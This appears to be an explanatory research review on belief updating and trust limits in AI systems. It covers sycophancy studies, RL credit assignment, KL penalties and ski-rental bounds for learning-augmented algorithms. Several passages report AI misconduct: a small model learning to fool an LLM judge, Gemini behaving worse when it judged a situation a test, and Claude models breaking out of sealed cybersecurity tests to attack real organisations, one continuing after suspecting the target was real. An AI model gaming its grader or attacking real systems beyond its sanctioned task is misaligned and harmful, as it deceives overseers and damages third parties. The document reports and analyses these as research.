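After Claude had given its own answer, a single unsupported sentence led it to adopt a false one for 95% of obscure facts and 72% of well-known ones. The lower rate for well-known facts is consistent with Bayes' rule, which requires more evidence to overturn a more confident belief, but 72% is still high for a claim with no support.

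The results in the middle column may not be due to the earlier answer alone, because the prompt in that version also included a statement that a new source disagreed. The models had initially answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. Jeripity Venkata also didn't vary the quality of the document, so that part of the argument depends on the contrast between Longpre's and Xie's results.

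Wording also affects whether models accept new evidence. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) presented the same false claims in 19 ways to 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Appeals to authority were more persuasive than most other forms, and hedged claims were less persuasive, which is reasonable if wording indicates reliability. But claims were also more persuasive in the tone people use with small children, even though that tone is no evidence that a claim is true. Larger models followed the context less often than smaller ones, but this trend may not extend to commercial systems, since Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted nearly every false statement that appeared alone.

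### Yielding to unsupported claims

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up a correct answer because the user seems to believe something else. They have usually explained it as a side effect of training models to win people's approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tests whether models instead give too much weight to any claim in their context.

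One experiment used multiple-choice questions that four commercial models (two versions of GPT-5.6, plus Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) had answered correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. The models often switched to the wrong option when the claim came from the user, and more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. They also switched more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. The results changed little when only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer, so the models don't seem to have switched to win approval.

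Giving weight to a reliable source is correct. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives 90% to its own answer and 2% to the option that a source recommends. The source is right with probability r, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to pick any of the nine wrong options. The recommended option becomes the more probable one when

0.02 × r > 0.90 × (1 − r)/9

which requires r to be above 83%. The model should therefore switch for a source that is right 95% of the time and keep its answer for a user who is right half the time.

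The models that yielded least to users also resisted sources described as trustworthy. In a test where half the claims were true and corrected a mistake, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's claims and 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. System prompts that warned against agreeing with the user also made models less responsive to trustworthy sources.

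Shapira and colleagues found a possible cause inside two much smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers but little to ordinary ones. This made the models less sycophantic and left their general abilities largely intact, but also made them less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. When they searched instead for the weights behind updating on reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 they found were also in the first set.

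### How many observations a belief is worth

Two models can both expect a coin to land heads half the time but need different amounts of evidence to change their answer. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in language models as a number of observations, like the prior weight in the friction example.

They gave a model evidence about a coin, either as a record of every toss or as a summary that stated only the counts. They then added 16 new tosses and asked for an estimate. If π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in the new tosses, they fitted

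estimate = c + a × π + S × κ

over many cases, and calculated the weight of the old evidence as 16 × a/S. For a Bayesian who starts with a flat prior and has seen 64 tosses, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64. If a model had an a of 0.6 and an S of 0.4, its 64 tosses would count as only 24.

The table shows how 64 tosses affected the answers of four of the nine models. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The two questions were how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses and what the probability of heads was on the next toss. The correct answer is 64 throughout.

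| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses when given the record, and as much as 9 to 151 when given the summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

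This matters for agents that save space by replacing a long record with a summary. In Qwen3.8-27B, the replacement would make the old evidence about four times as hard to outweigh, even though the summary adds no new information about the coin. In Qwen3.5-397B, it could make the old evidence less than half as hard to outweigh. Because the error can go either way, a developer can't correct it with a fixed multiplier.

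Li and colleagues suggest that the models form a new estimate from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count. When three of the models reasoned before answering and wrote down the counts, the 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The models' answers followed the written counts even when they had miscounted.

The nine models are all open-weight, and a coin is much simpler than most subjects an agent deals with. Li and colleagues also tested three commercial models, though they had less access to how these worked. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave the summary and the record each a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. So the problem doesn't affect every current system, and reasoning before answering may prevent it.

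### The locked chest

Text in the context affects one conversation, but reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it could make the model slower or quicker to abandon failing expectations in general. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this with a text game in which they could calculate the best decision exactly.

In the game, an agent must open a locked chest using a key or a hammer. Normally the key works on 80% of attempts and the hammer never works. In a fraction ν of games the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both kinds of game.

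Before the agent tries anything, the probability that the rule has changed is ν. If it has changed, k failures of the key in a row are certain. If it hasn't, they have a probability of 0.2^k. Bayes' rule then gives

P(changed after k failures) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

With ν at 5%, this is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three.

Suppose the agent has one attempt left and believes there is a probability p that the rule has changed. The hammer works with probability p and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − p). The hammer is the better choice when p is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, so the agent should switch after two failures. If the rule changes in 30% of games, one failure is enough. This trust horizon, the number of failures the agent should see before switching, depends only on how often the key jams and how often the rule changes.

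The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player. After each failure, the player switched to the hammer with a probability equal to the Bayesian probability that the game's rule had changed. The models learned to do the same. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded them only for winning, then made them more decisive.

| Situation | Probability that the rule has changed | Chose the hammer before reinforcement learning | Chose it afterwards | Better choice |
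|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changes in 5% of games, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| Rule changes in 5% of games, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| Rule changes in 30% of games, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

All the models' choices moved in the right direction, towards the key when one failure was weak evidence that the rule had changed and towards the hammer when the evidence was strong enough. Their choices no longer matched the probability of a change, because the reward depended on winning, not on accurate probabilities.

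The result was different when the training games rarely showed a timely switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the scripted games with ones whose player tried the key four times before switching. When players switched in 1 of every 23 decisions that followed two failures, across all the games, most training runs still learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning even made the switch rarer, because it kept rewarding use of the key, which usually works.

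The reason is how this kind of training assigns credit. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt in four wins, it scores 0.75 and the others score −0.25, which makes the model more likely to repeat what the winner did. If all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The model can therefore learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins.

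If a single attempt at a changed chest does this with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

Adding this up over all the changed chests in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. The chance that a run learned to switch was about one in ten when this number was 10, even when it was about 35, and about nine in ten when it was 80.

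Suppose a run has 102,400 attempts, 5% of chests have changed, and q is 2%. In groups of four, the run includes 1,280 groups with changed chests, and about 99 of them should succeed. In groups of 256, it includes only 20, so it can't reach 35 successful groups even if all 20 succeed. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of four, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised the result for groups of 256 to 10 of 10, because every repetition formed a new group.

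The figure of 35 applies only to this game and training method. The largest of these models had 85 million parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots, and all learned from an artificial language of 108 words. The researchers haven't yet repeated the reinforcement learning in a model pretrained on ordinary text.

### Penalties that tie a model to its starting version

The main experiment didn't limit how far the model could move from its starting version in response to rewards. With a strong penalty for moving away, a run needed about one and a half times as many successful groups. Developers often use such a penalty anyway because the reward may be wrong. The reward may come from another network trained to predict human preferences, which is most reliable on answers like those of the starting model.

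With such a penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence of the new model from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward/β)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, and exp(reward/β) replaces the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of the same result for agents that act over many steps.

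Suppose the starting model chooses the hammer in 1% of the cases where it should, and the hammer earns 1 point more than the key. The penalty then limits how often even a perfectly trained model will choose the hammer in those cases.

| β | Chooses the hammer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The model comes to prefer the hammer only if β is below 1/ln(99), or about 0.22. So β limits how far rewards can override the starting model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

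The right strength for the penalty depends on how reliable the reward is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems. When another language model judged the answers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to fool the judge, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty, its accuracy instead rose to 55.5%. When a program checked the answers, the penalty made almost no difference to that model and lowered the final accuracy of a smaller one from 52% to 44%. Some developers, including the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, have dropped the penalty for tasks where a program can check the answer.

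A developer can also keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference, so that the penalty ties the model to a recent version of itself instead of the original. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. The penalty gradually came to dominate the training signal, and progress slowed. NVIDIA then replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, usually after test scores had stalled or fallen, and the model began improving again.

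In theory, resetting the reference is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Each round multiplies the odds by exp(reward difference/β), so i rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/i. With β at 1, five rounds would raise the probability of choosing the hammer from 1% to 60%. Each reset therefore reduces the original model's influence, and the developer decides how often to reset.

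In practice, resets sometimes work better than this equivalence implies. When Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets beat a reference summary 78% of the time, compared with 62% for an ordinary penalty. No fixed penalty strength did as well as resets. They attribute this to the longer training between resets, which seems to lead the model to answers that the reward predicts more accurately. One of the four models they tested gained nothing from resets, and none had more than 2.8 billion parameters.

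### Drifting back towards pretraining

Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer safely or politely, but further training on surprisingly few examples can undo it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this happens because pretraining used far more data. Under their theoretical assumptions, a little new training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as fine-tuning, the fine-tuned behaviour would change about 1,000 times as much as the pretrained behaviour.

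One study tested whether models return to earlier behaviour more easily than they move away from it. Researchers saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. In all 27 comparisons, training error was lower when later copies were trained on earlier answers, which moved them back towards pretraining. However, some of the differences were very small, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

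In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training started out safest, but their scores fell fastest. The decline then slowed, as the researchers would expect once a model is close to its pretrained behaviour. A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews had the same result.

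The effect was stronger in larger models and in those pretrained on more text, which would be a concern for commercial systems if the trend continued. But the models tested had at most 13 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues didn't follow any of them through a full course of pretraining and safety training. The models also reverted only after the researchers trained them on contrary examples, so the experiments show how easily someone can reverse fine-tuning, not that it wears off with use.

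### Taking real events for tests

A model can accept that its observations contradict its training and still dismiss them as part of a test or a story. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post by an early user, reports that Gemini 3 often mistook real situations for evaluations and assumed that everything around it was fabricated. Its rejection of the current date fits this pattern. The model could also reproduce a string of characters that marks a set of test questions, so Google had probably trained it on a lot of test material. One conjecture is that this training led it to expect tests.

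More headlines won't correct the mistake, for the same reason that more articles couldn't rule out a forger in the earlier example. Here even a search may not help, because the model treats the results as probably fabricated too.

The mistake can also affect what a model does. *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes experiments in which Gemini sometimes behaved worse because it recognised that a situation was artificial. It tended to treat the situation as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences, rather than as a test of its behaviour.

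In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that one model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before its removal. According to Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet*, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and an older model continued its attack after suspecting that the target was real.

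An agent in that position doesn't need to be sure that its surroundings are real before it stops. Suppose an attack is worth 1 point in a test and does 1,000 points of harm in reality. If the probability that the target is real is p, attacking is worthwhile only when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 1,000

which requires p to be below about 0.1%. An agent that is 99% sure it is in a test should therefore stop and ask.

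## Is a fixed cut-off for trusting a model principled or arbitrary?

An agent unsure whether it was in a test could work out when to stop from the stakes alone. For many other limits on trust, designers had to pick a number, such as the threshold of an alarm or the length of a rollout. The ski-rental problem, a standard puzzle in computer science, shows which parts of such a limit can be derived mathematically and which someone has to choose.

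### Turning trust into a date

A skier doesn't know how long the season will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day, and buying them costs b once. In hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the number of days skied or b, whichever is smaller. Without a forecast, the skier can rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. This never costs more than twice the lowest possible cost, and no other fixed buying day gives a better guarantee. Companies face the same problem when they choose between renting cloud servers and buying machines.

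Now suppose the skier has a forecast of the season's length. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; a corrected version of a 2018 paper) starts with a skier who trusts the forecast completely. This skier buys on the first day if the forecast is at least b days and otherwise never buys. If the forecast is under b days but the season runs long, the skier keeps renting and can overpay without limit.

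Their safer rule uses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. The skier buys at the start of day λb if the forecast is for a long season, or day b/λ if it is for a short one.

With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, those are days 50 and 200. If a long forecast is right, the skier rents for 49 days and then buys, paying 149 when the lowest possible cost was 100. If the season instead ends on day 50, the skier has paid 149 when renting throughout would have cost 50. After a short forecast, the worst case is a season of 200 days or more, which costs 299 instead of 100. The table gives the highest cost as a multiple of the lowest possible one.

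| λ | Buys after a long forecast | Buys after a short forecast | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 100 | Day 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | Day 50 | Day 200 | 1.49 | 2.99 |
| 0.1 | Day 10 | Day 1,000 | 1.09 | 10.99 |
| Complete trust | Day 1 | Never | 1 | No limit |

In general, the two figures are at most 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ. Day 200 of skiing is a trust horizon, after which the skier overrides the short forecast. Day 50 instead marks the end of a waiting period before the skier acts on the long forecast.

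### Why no rule improves both figures

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives a short proof that no rule with a fixed buying day can improve one figure without worsening the other, apart from small rounding effects.

Suppose the forecast is for a very long season, and the skier wants to pay at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if it is right. Buying on day t costs t − 1 + b in total, so t can be at most λb + 1. But the season might end on day t, when renting throughout would have cost only t. The skier then overpays by a factor of

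(t − 1 + b)/t, which is at least 1 + (b − 1)/(λb + 1)

With b = 100, this is 2.94 for λ = 0.5 and 10 for λ = 0.1. As b grows, it approaches 1 + 1/λ, the figure that Kumar and colleagues' rule achieves.

The proof shows which pairs of figures are possible, but not whether 1.5 and 3 is better than 1.1 and 11. The better choice depends on how likely the forecast is to be wrong and how much the skier can afford to lose.

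By choosing the buying day at random, a skier who accepts paying, on average, up to three times the lowest possible cost when the forecast is wrong can reduce the ratio when it is right from 1.5 to about 1.22, for large b. Wei and Zhang proved that random rules also limit how low both ratios can go together, so the skier still has to choose how to trade one off against the other.

Some problems have almost no such trade-off. In paging, a computer with a small fast memory must choose which item to remove each time it needs space. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (2026) presents an algorithm that makes the best possible choices when its predictions are perfect. When they are bad, its guarantee is still within a constant of the best one available without predictions. A likely reason is that paging consists of many small decisions, so the computer can stop following predictions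 that turn out badly, whereas the skier makes one large purchase and can't return it.

### Deriving the date from a track record

A skier who knows how often the forecaster is right can calculate λ. In *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Benomar and Perchet (2025) assume that, however long the season turns out to be, the forecast is on the correct side of b with probability at least Q. They then find the λ that minimises their upper bound on the expected overpayment. Solving their formula for Q gives

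Q = (1 − λ)/(1 − λ + λ²)

A λ of 0.5 suits a forecaster who is right 67% of the time, and a λ of 0.1 suits one who is right 99% of the time. For a forecaster who is right 90% of the time, λ should be about 0.28, and the skier then pays on average at most 1.35 times the lowest possible cost.

This calculation assumes that the skier buys on day b after a short forecast instead of waiting until day b/λ. Buying earlier doesn't change either worst-case guarantee, because both also have to cover long forecasts, but it makes small errors more expensive. Suppose b is 100, λ is 0.5, the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 101. A skier who buys on day 100 pays 199, while one who plans to wait until day 200 pays 101. If the season lasts 300 days, the first skier still pays 199 and the second pays 299. The better date depends on whether small or large errors are more common, which can't be determined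 from Q.

A guarantee for perfect forecasts can also fail when the forecast is slightly wrong. Benomar and Perchet describe a person looking for an object somewhere along a straight road, in an unknown direction. Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to search each side alternately, doubling the distance each time, which can mean walking up to nine times the distance to the object. One plan that uses a forecast keeps this limit and lowers it to three times if the forecast is exact. But the searcher turns back exactly at the predicted spot, so if the object is one step further on, the walk can jump back to almost nine times the distance. Going a random distance past the predicted spot removes the jump but makes the walk slightly longer when the forecast is exact.

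A forecaster can also give a probability that the season will be long, so that the skier doesn't need to use the same buying day for every forecast of a long season. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) studies rules in which the buying day depends on this probability. Such rules need calibrated forecasts, meaning that 70% of the seasons given a 70% chance of being long turn out to be long.

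### Old data with an unknown bias

A designer may have plenty of old data but no record of how well it carries over to new settings. A company launching a product in Singapore, for example, might have sales figures only from the United States. In *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, Cheung and Lyu (2024) proved that, without a useful upper limit on the data's bias, an agent cannot both benefit from the data when it is accurate and do no worse than an agent without it when it is misleading.

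Suppose an agent will choose between actions A and B 10,000 times, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. In the old data, A averages 0 and B averages −0.1. Either nothing has changed or B now averages +0.1, and the agent can find out only by trying B. If it relies on the old data and tries B just 20 times, its estimate of B's average has a standard error of 0.22, which is too large to detect a change of 0.2 reliably. If B has improved, the agent may stay with A and lose about 1,000 in total reward. If it tries B often enough to be sure, it gives up much of the benefit of the old data. Even unlimited old data wouldn't help, because it would be the same whether or not B had changed.

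Cheung and Lyu's method, MIN-UCB, therefore requires the designer to supply V, an upper limit on how far the old averages can be from the new ones. The method calculates two optimistic scores for each action, each equal to the action's average reward plus a margin for uncertainty. The first score uses only new data, while the second combines old and new data and adds an extra margin for possible bias in the old data. The method keeps the lower score for each action, then takes the action whose score is highest.

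Let Δ be how much worse an action is than the best one. If the old average for that action happens to be exactly right, each old observation replaces

(1 − V/Δ)²

new ones in the guarantee, or none if V is at least Δ. With V at a quarter of Δ, an old observation is worth 56% of a new one, and with V at half of Δ it is worth 25%. So even perfectly accurate data has no guaranteed value if the designer can't rule out a bias as large as Δ.

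Cheung and Lyu point out that the agent can't avoid this problem by estimating V from its new data. The friction estimate had a similar problem, since its switching point of σ²/δ² depended on an error that the robot couldn't measure in time. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends the approach to rewards that depend on features of the situation, using a measure of bias that accounts for its direction.

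### Learning the cut-off over repeated tasks

An agent that faces the same kind of task many times can learn how much trust works best. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (Khodak, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for ski rental and job scheduling. In the scheduling problem, a computer has to run jobs of unknown length on one processor, given a forecast of each job's length. λ again controls how closely the computer follows the forecasts.

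Once a batch of jobs is finished, the computer knows how accurate the forecasts were, so it can calculate what every possible λ would have guaranteed. It then picks the next λ at random, favouring values with a good record. Let B be the largest possible average forecast error per job. Over T batches, the computer's average guarantee is worse than that of the best single λ by at most

9B × (1 + √(T × ln(T)/2)) / T

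If B is 1, this bound on the shortfall is 1.46 after 100 batches, 0.19 after 10,000 and 0.02 after a million. Ignoring the forecasts guarantees a total waiting time of at most twice the lowest possible, so a shortfall of 1.46 makes the result for 100 batches nearly worthless. The computer may learn much faster in practice, because the bound covers the worst possible sequence of batches.

The guarantee holds even if future tasks don't resemble past ones, but it requires a known limit on forecast errors or, for ski rental, on the length of the season and the price of skis. The agent must also find out after each task how good the forecast was. When the skier can buy at any moment and is learning the best moment as well as λ, the season lengths must not cluster too tightly. If they did, a tiny change in the buying time could change the cost of many seasons at once.

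The comparison is only with the best single λ. If the forecasts are excellent in winter and useless in spring, the agent learns a compromise λ that may suit neither season, unless someone sets it to treat the seasons separately.

### Handing over when performance holds

Designers can also make a limit on trust depend on results during training. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) start with an existing policy, called the guide, which may be imperfect. The guide controls the first h steps of each attempt, and a new policy, the learner, controls the rest. At first, h covers nearly the whole attempt, so the learner only has to finish a task that is almost complete. Each time the pair's performance reaches a threshold β, h is reduced, until the learner acts alone.

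The guide chooses actions instead of predicting outcomes, but its designer must also decide how long to rely on it. Uchendu and colleagues compared their method with a version that chose h at random for each attempt, regardless of performance. The table gives scores out of 100 for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and success rates for a simulated arm picking up a particular object.

| Task and starting data | No guide | Handover based on performance | Random handover |
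|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 100,000 recorded steps | 32.8 | 86.7 | 56.2 |
| Maze, 1 million recorded steps | 92.8 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Grasping, 20 demonstrations | 29% | 54% | 53% |
| Grasping, 2,000 demonstrations | 15% | 52% | 57% |

The performance-based handover had a large advantage in only one of these cases, although it also sped up early learning in the grasping tasks. Uchendu and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit may come from the useful situations the guide reaches, and less from the order in which the learner meets them. If so, having a handover matters more than its timing.

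The designer still chooses β and the sequence of values for h. A bad guide can also delay the handover, which depends on performance. Uchendu and colleagues mention a guide trained to stand still in a maze, which would hold the learner back until the handover was complete. Such a guide keeps performance low, so it could stay in control for longer than under a fixed schedule.

### Dates against triggers

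A fixed cut-off takes little computation and is easy to audit, since anyone can check whether the skier bought on day 50. It is also hard for an adversary to bring forward, because staged failures don't change the date. By contrast, six staged failures in a row at the start would make the earlier sequential test of 80% against 50% reject a correct model.

But an adversary who knows the day of purchase can end the season on that day, which is the worst case for the skier. Wei and Zhang's proof depends on this. Choosing the day at random makes the adversary's task harder, but it also makes the skier's behaviour harder for an auditor to predict.

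The main objection to fixed cut-offs is that they ignore the case at hand. An agent that always drops its model after 50 attempts discards good models for no reason. It also keeps bad ones too long, since the sequential test could detect a true rate of 50% after about 21 attempts. Similarly, a skier with a forecast of 30 days knows by day 31 that it was wrong, but keeps renting until day 200 under the rule with λ = 0.5.

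Triggers based on evidence also involve choices, such as the sequential test's threshold and, more importantly, its alternative hypothesis. A hundredfold change in the threshold only doubles the test's delay, whereas cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.1 almost quadruples the worst-case cost of a wrong forecast.

In their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress that the guarantees depend on the skier fixing λ before anyone knows the forecast's error. A trigger that adjusts trust during a task therefore needs a signal of the error that the agent can observe in time, and a new proof that acting on this signal is safe.

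Designers can combine the two approaches by letting evidence trigger an early override and setting a date by which trust ends or a person reviews the model. Some planners similarly stopped rollouts at the first sign of uncertainty and never let them exceed ten steps. Such a deadline would have removed the guide that stood still.

### The rule for distrust is also built in

A designer who is unhappy with a fixed date can replace it with a trigger, and then let the agent learn the trigger's threshold. But the designer also chose the settings of the learning method, and any procedure for checking those settings would raise the same question.

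The regress does little harm if each further choice matters less than the one before. In the scheduling problem, a badly chosen fixed λ can give very poor results. An agent that learns λ gets within 0.19 of the best fixed value after 10,000 batches when B is 1, so its designer doesn't need to know the best value in advance. The designer's assumptions still matter, because the 0.19 bound would be ten times as large if the forecast errors could be ten times as large.

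Testing across many tasks can therefore stop the regress, but only if the agent survives its early mistakes and can tell after each task how other cut-offs would have performed. Ski seasons meet the second condition, because anyone who knows how long a season lasted can calculate the cost of every λ. A robot that stops trusting its simulator usually doesn't find out what would have happened if it had kept trusting it, because, like the agents in Cheung and Lyu's proof, it learns only about the actions it takes.

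The results of past tasks are also old data. A company might set a cut-off from 10,000 deliveries in one city and then send its robots to another, where the simulator is wrong in different ways. To rely on the old cut-off, the company needs a limit on how much the cities differ, which it can't get from deliveries in the first city alone.

An agent making a one-time, irreversible decision has no series of tasks to learn from. If the model's track record is also unknown, the designer has to decide how large a loss would be acceptable if the model were wrong. The ski-rental bounds then give the smallest loss the agent must accept when the model is right in order to stay within that limit when it is wrong.
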